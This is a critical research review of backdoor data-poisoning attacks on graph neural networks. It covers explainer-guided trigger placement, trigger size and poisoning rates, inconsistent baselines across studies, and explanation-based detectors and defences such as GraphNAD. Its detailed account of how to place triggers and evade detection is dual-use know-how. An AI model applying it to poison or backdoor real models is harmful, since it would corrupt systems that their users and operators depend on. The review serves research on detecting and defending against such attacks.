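Ranking nodes by degree or closeness takes no account of what a classifier has learned. An explainer takes a trained model and one graph and scores how much each part of the graph contributes to the prediction. Xu, Xue and Picek used these scores to choose where to place the trigger. In their experiments, the attack worked better with the trigger at the nodes that contribute least than at those that contribute most, but no better than at randomly chosen nodes.

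### How GNNExplainer scores edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph G_S that is enough for the trained model to make its prediction. Leaving node features aside, they choose the subgraph that maximises the mutual information with the predicted label Y:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give about 0.29 bits. H(Y) is constant because the model is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one for which the model's prediction has the lowest entropy.

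Trying every subgraph is impractical. A molecule with 31 bonds has about 2.1 billion subsets of bonds. Ying and colleagues therefore learn a mask, which multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1. With M for the mask's parameters and σ for the function that squeezes them into that range, the practical version minimises

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \text{size penalty} + \text{entropy penalty}$$

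where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The first term is small when the masked graph still gets the label y. The size penalty favours masks that keep few edges, and the entropy penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, and a threshold then removes the edges with low values. In graph classification the important edges need not be connected to each other, because the readout combines nodes from every part of the graph.

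Ying and colleagues tried the method on the Mutagenicity dataset, which Xu, Xue and Picek later used in their attack. In the examples they show, it picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. They measured accuracy only on artificial node classification tasks, where the correct edges are known by construction. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* benchmarked several explainers and found them less faithful to the model on real graphs than on artificial ones. The review *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* points out that the scores can also change between runs on the same graph. This happens because each run trains a new mask.

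### From edge scores to node scores

Suppose a graph has the edges a–b, b–c, c–d and c–e. A simplified model adds up a contribution from each edge and converts the total into a probability for the predicted class. The contributions are +2.0 for a–b, −0.5 for b–c, −0.5 for c–d and +0.1 for c–e. The total is 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75.

Without penalties, the best mask keeps a–b and c–e and removes the other two edges, which raises the probability to 0.89. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) similarly proves that, in a simple linear case, the best subgraph contains exactly the edges that raise the score. A modest size penalty would also remove c–e, because it contributes little. A low mask value can therefore mean that an edge hardly matters, like c–e, or that it lowers the predicted probability, like b–c.

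An attacker has to convert these edge scores into a ranking of nodes. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the usual approach, which takes the highest-scoring edges and treats the nodes they join as important. This does not rank the remaining nodes, so an attacker who wants the least important ones needs another rule. Xu, Xue and Picek do not state which rule they use. Two simple options are to sum or average the mask values of a node's edges. The table compares these options when training stops with mask values of 0.9 for a–b, 0.2 for b–c and c–d, and 0.3 for c–e. The last column shows a different measure of importance, which is how much the probability changes if the attacker deletes the node.

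| Node | Degree | Sum of mask values | Average mask value | Change in probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| b | 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| c | 3 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| d | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| e | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The two least important nodes are d and e if ranked by the sum. They have no edge between them, so a one-edge trigger would add one. Ranking by the average selects d and c instead, and the same trigger would change nothing because they already share an edge.

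The sum also tends to rank nodes with few edges as least important. In a molecule these would often be hydrogen atoms, which have a single bond. Least-important placement would then resemble lowest-degree placement, which did much worse than random placement on Twitter. Some versions of GNNExplainer avoid the conversion by learning a separate mask for nodes, and node masks were more reliable than edge masks in the benchmark of explainers.

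### Three placements compared

Xu, Xue and Picek train a GNN on clean data and run GNNExplainer on each graph they want to poison. They then insert the trigger at the graph's t most important nodes, its t least important nodes or, for comparison, t random nodes, and relabel the graph. The trigger's size is 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, its density is 0.8, and the poisoning rate is 5%. The table gives the attack success rates for GIN on Mutagenicity and on facebook_ct1, a set of social network graphs.

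| ASR on GIN | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 98.24% | 93.66% | 97.69% |
| facebook_ct1 | 100% | 95.35% | 100% |

On Mutagenicity, the 4.0-point gap between placing the trigger on the least and most important nodes exceeds sampling error if the test set has more than about 200 non-target graphs. A test set made up of a fifth of the 4,337 molecules would have about 400. Random placement is ahead of the least important nodes by 0.55 points, but confirming a gap that small would take more than 5,000 non-target graphs, which is more than the whole dataset contains.

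The facebook_ct1 rates come from about 166 graphs, so the attack on the most important nodes failed on about eight. The other two placements succeeded on every graph, including those eight. If placement made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

These calculations account only for the uncertainty from the choice of test graphs. Xu, Xue and Picek report no repeated runs or standard deviations, and a different training run could easily change the outcome for a few graphs. The two datasets agree, which makes it more likely that choosing the most important nodes is a real disadvantage. Neither dataset gives evidence that the explainer improves on random placement.

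Sampling error is just as much of a problem in the same comparison on GraphSAGE with facebook_ct1. With 166 graphs, two success rates near 90% must differ by about 6.5 points, or 11 graphs, to exceed sampling error. Near 80%, they must differ by almost 9 points. Smaller differences between placements on GraphSAGE are therefore weak evidence for any of them. Differences in the clean accuracy drop need similar caution. If the two classes are about equal in size, the test set has about 330 graphs, and two accuracies near 80% must differ by about 6 points.

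The trigger may also have been too strong for placement to matter much. Six random atoms in an average molecule have about one bond among them, while a six-node trigger with a density of 0.8 has about 12 edges. Inserting it increases the molecule's total number of bonds by more than a third. The contrast formula used earlier for trigger size gives a C of about 11 here, compared with 4.9 for the default trigger on Twitter. Success rates were already near 100%, so even a perfect placement rule could add only one or two percentage points.

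A smaller trigger would leave more room for improvement. At 5%, the smallest size Xu, Xue and Picek tested, a Mutagenicity trigger has only two nodes, so placing it means choosing which two atoms to join. Comparing random and least-important placement at that size over many runs would better test the explainer's value.

The explainer adds little computing time. It takes about 0.65 seconds per graph, so explaining 5% of all the Mutagenicity molecules, or 217 graphs, would take under two and a half minutes.

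### The argument for the least important nodes

The argument for placing the trigger at these nodes is that the edit preserves the evidence for the original class, the model learns the trigger more easily, and the change is harder to notice.

Ying and colleagues' results make the claim about class evidence plausible for molecules. If a mutagen owes its label to an NO₂ group, a trigger placed elsewhere should leave the group intact. But a low score does not guarantee that part of a graph is irrelevant. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that GNNExplainer's objective captures sufficiency, meaning whether a subgraph is enough to produce the prediction. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either is enough, the size penalty may leave only one in the mask. The other would then score low although it also supports the label, and the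 trigger could overwrite it.

Preserving class evidence may not help the attacker. Yang and colleagues argue that triggers in weak features hardly affect what the model learns about normal graphs. But a molecule that keeps its NO₂ group and is labeled "non-mutagen" contradicts the clean examples more directly than one that has lost the group. If the model fails to learn the trigger, such examples could reduce clean accuracy more. At test time, the intact group is also still evidence against the target label.

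The same contradiction could make the trigger easier to learn. If a poisoned graph still looks like its original class, only the trigger explains the new label. But when the trigger has overwritten the class evidence, the model can associate the label with the missing evidence and learn less about the trigger. This would explain the lower success rates on GIN when the trigger is placed on the most important nodes. Yang and colleagues also report the opposite argument, that prominent features help a model learn the trigger efficiently, but the GIN results do not support it.

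Random placement may do as well as placement chosen with an explainer because it seldom covers many of the important nodes. If six of a molecule's 30 atoms are important, a six-node trigger placed at random covers only 1.2 of them on average. Errors in the explainer's ranking would further narrow the gap between the two placements.

GNNExplainer also scores only the edges a graph already has, while a dense trigger consists mostly of new edges. An atom that contributes little with one bond could have a large influence with five. To find where a trigger is easiest to learn, the attacker would need to measure the effect of inserting it, which the mask does not do.

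### Is the change harder to notice?

Xu, Xue and Picek did not test whether placing the trigger on unimportant nodes makes it harder to notice, which depends on how the defender looks for it. A defender who inspects the features that a clean model relies on might overlook a change elsewhere in the graph. But a defender who receives a poisoned dataset usually trains a model on it, and that model learns to rely on the trigger, so nodes that were unimportant to the attacker's clean model can become important to the defender's.

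Two detection methods also use explainers. *XGBD* trains a helper model on the suspect dataset and uses an explainer to find the subgraph behind each prediction, because explanations for poisoned graphs differ from those for clean ones. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates seven measures for each training graph, six of them from a run of GNNExplainer. The measures include how well the important subgraph alone reproduces the prediction and how quickly the mask's training loss falls. The method compares these values with those of known clean graphs and flags a graph when enough of them look suspicious.

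They tested both methods against random and least-important placement, along with an older detector that uses a single explainability score. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned graphs a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Flagging every graph would score 0.33 because they poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Detector | F1, random placement | F1, least important nodes |
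|---|---|---|
| Seven measures, best setting | 0.809 | 0.797 |
| XGBD | 0.608 | 0.741 |
| Single explainability score | 0.537 | 0.569 |

Least-important placement is slightly harder to detect with the seven measures and easier with the other two methods. The results for the seven measures vary by dataset, with a lower best F1 score for least-important placement on PROTEINS (0.798 against 0.908) and MUTAG, and a higher one on the other four datasets.

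The two sets of attacks are not matched, however. The averages cover 544 attacks with random placement and 159 on the least important nodes, and the latter had a higher average ASR (0.82 compared with 0.66). Downer and colleagues find that stronger attacks may be easier to detect, so this difference could mask a real benefit from placing the trigger on the least important nodes. Their results show no sign that this placement hides a trigger from explanation-based detection, but it might still help at equal attack strength. The results also do not cover other ways of noticing a change.

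### Node features instead of subgraphs

Xu, Abad and Picek (*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, 2023) again found that triggers worked better in the least important positions than in the most important ones. They attacked node classification on Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of publications linked by citations. Each node's features record which words from a fixed list occur in the publication. The trigger changes 5% of these features, or about 72 of 1,433 in Cora, but no edges. GNNExplainer selects the features separately for each node.

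They trained on 20% of the nodes and poisoned 10% of the training nodes, all from outside the target class. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Dataset and model | Most important features | Least important features | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.08% ± 0.29 | 98.65% ± 0.06 | 8.57 |
| Cora, GAT | 97.91% ± 0.12 | 99.89% ± 0.03 | 1.98 |
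| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.70% ± 0.10 | 98.96% ± 0.07 | 1.26 |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.54% ± 0.09 | 99.88% ± 0.03 | 1.34 |

All four gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. They also exceed sampling error, since each test set is large. Cora, for example, has 2,708 nodes, which leaves at least 1,500 for the test even without the target class. Clean accuracy drops by less than one point in every case, and the drop hardly depends on the trigger's position.

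To investigate the cause, they ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored models and checked how many of the trigger's features it ranked near the top. If the trigger covers 72 features and 54 are among the 72 most important, the recall score is 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.05. Most test nodes scored above 0.5, and nodes that received the target label generally scored higher than the rest. This fits the point about detection, because features that were unimportant to a clean model had become important to the backdoored model.

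The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger in the most important features. Failed attacks there also had high recall scores, and the model gave every node in those attacks its original label. Xu, Abad and Picek conclude that the model was still responding to the original class pattern in the same positions. This resembles the explanation for molecules, where a trigger in important positions also has to compete with existing class evidence.

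For several reasons, the result does not carry over to subgraph triggers. A word feature always occupies the same column, so the model can learn a separate weight for it, but a node in a graph has no fixed position. Changing features leaves every edge in place, while inserting a subgraph alters degrees and the paths along which information travels. Node classification labels the node that carries the trigger, whereas a graph classifier mixes the trigger with the rest of the host graph. Xu, Abad and Picek leave the same analysis for graph classification to future work.

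They also did not test random placement. Their experiment shows that the most important features are a poor place for the trigger, but choosing features at random might work as well as using the explainer, as it did for subgraphs on GIN.

### Attacks that favour important nodes

Motif-Backdoor places its trigger on nodes with high importance scores, and the full attack did better than random placement, most clearly on GCN. This result seems to contradict Xu, Xue and Picek, but the two attacks measure importance differently.

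| Attack | What makes a node or subgraph important | Where the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Xue and Picek | Its edges are enough to support the model's prediction | The trigger avoids it |
| Motif-Backdoor | Deleting the node changes the model's confidence, in either direction | The trigger goes there |
| Sheng and colleagues | The node has many edges and short paths to others | The trigger goes there |
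| Explanatory-subgraph attack | It carries information relevant to the target label | It forms the trigger |

The earlier example shows how the first two measures can disagree. Node d counts against the prediction, so GNNExplainer gives it the lowest score of the five nodes. Deleting d changes the probability four times as much as deleting e, so Motif-Backdoor's score would rank d above e. In a two-class problem, evidence against the original class is also evidence for the target class. An attacker using GNNExplainer could therefore treat a node like d as unimportant, while one using Motif-Backdoor's score could consider it a good position for the trigger.

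The triggers also differ in size. Motif-Backdoor uses at most four nodes, so its trigger may need an influential position to have much effect, whereas a trigger covering 20% of a molecule has a large effect anywhere. Settling the dispute would require inserting the same trigger at the nodes each measure ranks highest and lowest, with random placement as a baseline and the same victim model throughout.

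The explanatory-subgraph attack, which Yang and colleagues describe in their survey, uses importance to design the trigger. The trigger contains structure and features relevant to the target label, which strengthens the link between trigger and label and keeps changes to the data small. An attacker can still place this trigger on unimportant nodes, because its content and its position in the host graph are separate choices. The attack's success rate would need a clean-model baseline, as with motifs that are common in the target class.

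Another attack in the survey, for node classification, deletes the edges that an explainer identifies as critical to the target node and prioritizes the most important features. Xu, Abad and Picek recommend the opposite for features. Deleting the critical edges may remove much of the evidence for competing classes, which would make the important features a better place for the trigger.

### Access to a trained model

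An explainer needs a trained model, so this attack, like Motif-Backdoor's placement step, requires more access than the usual threat model allows. GNNExplainer also uses the model's gradients, and Xu, Abad and Picek explicitly assume that the attacker knows the target model's gradients on the chosen training data. The attacker then inserts the backdoor by retraining a clean model.

The attacker also needs a model at test time, whereas random placement requires only the trigger. The important nodes differ from graph to graph, so the attacker must run the explainer on each new graph before inserting the trigger.

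An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a substitute on similar data and explain its predictions instead. Motif-Backdoor also uses a substitute, which it calls a shadow model, but to compute a different score. The substitute may rely on different parts of the graph than the victim's model does, which would make its ranking of nodes partly wrong. If the ranking were uninformative, an attacker trying to avoid important nodes would in effect be placing the trigger at random, which did no worse on GIN. An attacker targeting the most influential nodes would lose the advantage that justified the extra access.

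## What later studies found when they repeated the random-subgraph attack

Other researchers have mostly run the attack by Zhang and colleagues as a baseline for comparison with their own new attack or defence. They report success rates from 18% to 100%, with large differences even on the same dataset.

### Which baselines are the same attack

*Graph Backdoor*, the earliest of these studies, did not test the random-subgraph attack. Xi and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues only as concurrent work and compare their tailored triggers with two simpler versions of their own method. One uses a complete subgraph of three nodes that share an optimised feature vector. The other optimises both the edges and the features of a single trigger. On WinMal, a set of call graphs from Windows programs, these versions reached attack success rates of 87.2% and 94.4% with GraphSAGE, compared with 100% for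 tailored triggers. Neither figure measures how well a random subgraph works, because the triggers have optimised features and the attacker sets the model's weights.

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ER attack as a baseline for its own method, TRAP, which uses the gradients of a substitute GCN to choose five edges to add or delete in each graph. The ER trigger had five nodes and a density of 0.8, and the poisoning rate was 5%. The paper does not describe the trigger's placement.

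*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes ABARC, an attack that changes the features of randomly chosen nodes within realistic limits and leaves the edges unchanged. Its baseline is a fixed subgraph that the paper attributes to Zhang and colleagues, but the paper does not give the subgraph's size or density or mention the ER model.

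*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* proposes a defence, GraphNAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention. The study attacks GIN by default, with triggers containing 20% of the average number of nodes and a poisoning rate of 5%. It takes other settings from the original papers, which for this attack are a density of 0.8 and random placement.

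Several similar baselines differ too much from the original attack to include in the comparison. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) used fixed ER triggers in its baseline but left the labels correct, which makes the attack harder. *BadImplant* planted three triggers at once, and Zheng and colleagues limited the ER trigger to four nodes.

### The results side by side

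In the table, ASRs are percentages and accuracy drops are percentage points. Trigger sizes for *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* assume rounding up, and the numbers of poisoned graphs are calculated from the stated rates. Where a row lists three models, the results are in the same order.

| Dataset | Study | Trigger nodes | Poisoned graphs | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
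| COLLAB | Zhang and colleagues | 15 | 166 | GIN | 75 | 3 |
| COLLAB | *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | 15 | 200 | GIN | 77.5 | not given |
| PROTEINS | *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | 8 | 45 | GIN | 96.3 | not given |
| PROTEINS | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 56 | GIN | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| PROTEINS | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 56 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 33.3, 25.8, 33.3 | 0.0, 1.9, 4.1 |
| PROTEINS | Dong and colleagues | not given | 11 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 98.2, 98.2, 98.2 | 0.3, 0.0, 0.4 |
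| Fingerprint | *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | 2 | 66 | GIN | 91.7 | not given |
| Fingerprint | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 73 | GIN | 38.6 | 3.1 |
| Fingerprint | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 73 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 29.5, 36.0, 42.0 | 1.5, −1.9, 0.5 |
| Fingerprint | Dong and colleagues | not given | 17 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 94.0, 96.4, 96.4 | 1.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
| AIDS | *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | 4 | 80 | GIN | 80.9 | not given |
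| AIDS | Dong and colleagues | not given | 20 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 98.0, 100, 99.0 | 0.4, 0.0, 0.2 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 217 | GIN | 92.1 | 6.6 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 217 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 83.6, 50.8, 86.8 | 2.7, 3.6, 3.7 |
| WinMal | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 68 | GIN | 60.0 | 8.8 |
| WinMal | Yang and colleagues | 5 | 68 | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | 49.1, 40.0, 58.2 | 1.5, −2.3, 3.6 |

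COLLAB is the only dataset here that Zhang and colleagues also used. The two success rates agree within sampling error, but the backdoor may account for more of the later one. Zhang and colleagues' clean model assigned the target label to 52% of the graphs with an inserted trigger, while the model cleaned with GraphNAD assigned it to only 0.74%. The later study may have used a different target class that a clean model seldom assigns by mistake, in which case nearly all of its 77.5% success rate came from the backdoor.

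None of these studies repeated the attack on the Twitter or Bitcoin ego networks. The original evidence for a learned trigger was strongest on Twitter, and these studies did not independently check that result.

The result on FRANKENSTEIN also agrees fairly well with earlier work. The dataset appears to contain the same 4,337 molecules as Mutagenicity in a different encoding. Xu, Xue and Picek's random-placement control, which is essentially the original attack, reached 98.24% on Mutagenicity with GIN, compared with 92.1% here on FRANKENSTEIN.

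With GIN, the attack success rate differs between studies by 49 points on PROTEINS and 53 points on Fingerprint, far more than sampling error can explain.

These studies give little evidence of how much the attack lowers a model's accuracy. Of the 16 accuracy drops that Yang and colleagues report for these models, only those for GIN on FRANKENSTEIN and WinMal exceed sampling error. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* does not give the accuracy of its clean models, so readers cannot calculate the drops.

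### Why the rates differ

Trigger size is the most obvious possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger at 20% of the average graph's nodes, which gives eight nodes for PROTEINS and about 157 for WinMal. Yang and colleagues used five nodes on every dataset, which is 13% of an average PROTEINS graph and 0.6% of an average WinMal graph.

But trigger size cannot explain the results on Fingerprint, where five nodes are more than half of an average graph. A five-node trigger has eight edges on average, more than the whole host graph usually has, but the attack succeeded on only 39% of graphs with GIN. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, a two-node trigger with a single edge succeeded on 91.7%. The two studies used different versions of the dataset, one with three classes and one with four, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

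The models are a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues used small networks, with layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and a max readout, which keeps only the largest value in each position of the node vectors. A trigger that changes GIN's usual summed readout can therefore leave a max readout unchanged. For example, if a trigger raises the value in one position from 2 to 4 at five nodes, and another node in the host graph already has a 5 in that position, the sum rises by 10 but the maximum stays at 5.

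Short training may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs in batches of 100 graphs, or about 450 updates on PROTEINS and 1,650 on FRANKENSTEIN. Their baseline worked best on FRANKENSTEIN, which also had about four times as many poisoned graphs as PROTEINS. Running the same attack with a summed readout and longer training would show how much these settings matter.

On PROTEINS, most of their backdoored models may not have learned the trigger. Their clean models misclassify between 26% and 30% of the graphs. If those errors fall equally on both classes, a clean model gives the target label to about that share of non-target graphs. The baseline's success rates for GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are between 26% and 33%. With about 66 test graphs, the difference from the clean models' rate is well within sampling error.

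Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with layers twice as wide. The baseline's ASR fell from 50% to 40% on average over all four models and datasets, and from 47% to 18% on PROTEINS with GIN. They conclude that a universal trigger weakens as the model becomes more complex. But results would also be unstable if the smaller models had barely learned the backdoor, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs that could separate the two explanations.

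Dong and colleagues, by contrast, report a surprisingly high success rate for the random-subgraph baseline. Their attacker has access to only 1% of each dataset, or about 11 graphs in PROTEINS, yet the baseline succeeds on 98% of the test graphs. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 49 Twitter graphs and reached 82%.

In the same experiment, Dong and colleagues also tested a version of GTA that tailors only the trigger's edges to each graph, and its results make this harder to believe. It reached between 48% and 62% on AIDS, while the fixed subgraph reached at least 98%. They take the weak result as evidence that changing edges alone is inadequate, but the fixed subgraph is also supposed to change only edges. Either the tailored triggers were poorly optimised, or the two baselines differed in some unstated setting.

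They also misdescribe the original attack. They say that existing attacks, including Zhang and colleagues', use triggers of three to five nodes, but the original triggers on Twitter and COLLAB were much larger. The 98% result is therefore weak evidence that a random subgraph needs only 11 examples.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

Yang and colleagues' comparison was fair to the baseline by one measure, the number of edges each attack may change. TRAP changes five node pairs per graph, while a five-node trigger with a density of 0.8 changes about seven or eight, depending on the dataset.

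The attacks differ much more in the purpose of those edits. TRAP chooses edges to move a trained substitute model's prediction towards the target label, while the baseline chooses them at random. Yang and colleagues compare the resulting graphs to adversarial examples, but they do not report how often TRAP's edits change a clean model's output, so part of TRAP's advantage may not come from poisoning. The attacker must also use the substitute model again for every test graph.

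Tuning also favoured the new methods. Yang and colleagues varied TRAP's poisoning rate and number of edits, and Dong and colleagues chose two of ABARC's settings based on its results. Neither group reports a similar search for the baseline.

ABARC has another advantage because it changes node features, while the baseline is supposed to change only edges. In graphs of molecules and proteins, features such as atom types may be much easier for a model to detect than rearranged edges.

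The attacks in Yang and colleagues' study also appear to have used different test graphs. On PROTEINS, the baseline's success rates are exact fractions of 66 graphs, whereas TRAP's are fractions of 45 and most of GTA's are fractions of 29. This rules out a paired comparison and leaves a wide margin of error, though it does not in itself favour any method. TRAP's lead over the baseline still exceeds sampling error in 14 of the 16 combinations of smaller model and dataset, although only barely in one of the 14.

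Dong and colleagues apparently tested every attack on the same number of graphs, but they do not say whether they excluded graphs from the target class. They inserted triggers into a quarter of the test graphs, or 56 graphs for PROTEINS. If they chose these at random, about 33 already belonged to the target class. Including them would hardly affect a success rate of 55 out of 56, since the attack failed on at most one of the other 23 or so.

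Counting target-class graphs as successes matters much more once a defence is in place. Dong and colleagues used randomized subsampling, removing 40% of the nodes in each copy of a graph and setting 40% of the remaining features to zero. On PROTEINS with GCN, the baseline attack's success rate fell to 39 out of 56. If all 33 target-class graphs were among those 39, the attack succeeded on only six of the other 23.

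### Who has a reason to report a weak baseline

Researchers who propose a new attack benefit when the random-subgraph attack does badly. They need not be acting in bad faith, since they naturally spend more effort on their own method and may not investigate a low baseline result. Researchers who propose a defence have the opposite incentive, because removing a backdoor is impressive only if the backdoor worked.

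The random-subgraph attack tends to do better in papers that propose a defence than in papers that propose another attack. On GIN, Yang and colleagues' attack paper reports 47.0% on PROTEINS and 38.6% on Fingerprint, while the defence paper *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* reports 96.3% and 91.7%. The ER baseline in Zheng and colleagues' attack paper also did better when Chen and colleagues reran it to test a defence. With so few studies, this pattern could be due to chance differences in models and data.

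ABARC is an exception, but it still fits the incentive. Its main claim is that it remains effective under defences, and a strong baseline does little to weaken that claim as long as the baseline fails under defence. Without a defence, the baseline averages 97.6% over three models and three datasets, compared with 98.6% for ABARC, and none of the nine differences exceeds sampling error. With randomized subsampling, the baseline averages 71.6% and ABARC averages 95.5%.

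Xi and colleagues reported 100% for GTA on WinMal with GraphSAGE, but Yang and colleagues obtained 16.1% with the same dataset and architecture. Much of this drop is probably due to a different threat model, since Yang and colleagues allowed GTA only to poison the training data. The 16.1% is a fair measure of GTA as a poisoning attack, but it does not contradict the original result.

### The attack's standing against newer methods

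*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* compares three attacks without promoting any of them. Averaged over its four datasets, the ASR is 96.8% for GTA, 86.6% for the random subgraph and 75.4% for Motif-Backdoor. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two. The difference depends on PROTEINS, where the random subgraph reached 96.3% and Motif-Backdoor only 42.7%. On the other three datasets, Motif-Backdoor averages three points higher than the random subgraph.

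The difference in trigger size explains at least some of this. The random trigger for PROTEINS has eight nodes here, while Motif-Backdoor's default still has at most four. An attacker who can use a larger trigger might therefore gain little from choosing a rare motif.

The study describes its success rates as averages over five runs, but those for the random subgraph seem to come from a single run. They equal 79 of 82 graphs on PROTEINS, 131 of 162 on AIDS and 143 of 156 on Fingerprint, and an average of five runs would usually not correspond to a whole number of graphs. Margins of error of four to six percentage points are therefore appropriate for these rates, not counting variation between runs.

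The poisoning rate can also change the ranking. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* tested several methods at different attack budgets on networks with more than one type of node or edge. At a budget of 1%, a version of the random-subgraph attack called SBA-Sample averaged 35.2% and GTA 83.1%. At 10%, SBA-Sample reached 93.8% and GTA 81.6%. These figures are for node classification and do not carry over to whole graphs, but they show that comparing attacks only at a low budget can make the older attack look much weaker than it is at higher budgets.

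Defences have also improved. GraphNAD reduced the success rate of the random-subgraph attack to between 0.6% and 1.5% on all four datasets when the defender had a small amount of clean data. The PROTEINS result needs caution because the cleaned model gave the target label to 1.5% of non-target graphs with a trigger but misclassified 29% of clean graphs. If the trigger no longer affected its predictions, nearly all of its errors on clean graphs would be in the target class, and it would misclassify about 70% of that class. The defence may therefore have made the model less likely to give any graph the target label, or the trigger may now make the model less likely to give that label.

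The random-subgraph attack was the hardest of the three to remove when the defender had no clean data from the original source. When GraphNAD used NCI1 molecules in place of AIDS molecules, the attack still succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for both GTA and Motif-Backdoor. With NCI109, a related set, it succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with at most 1.0% for the other two.
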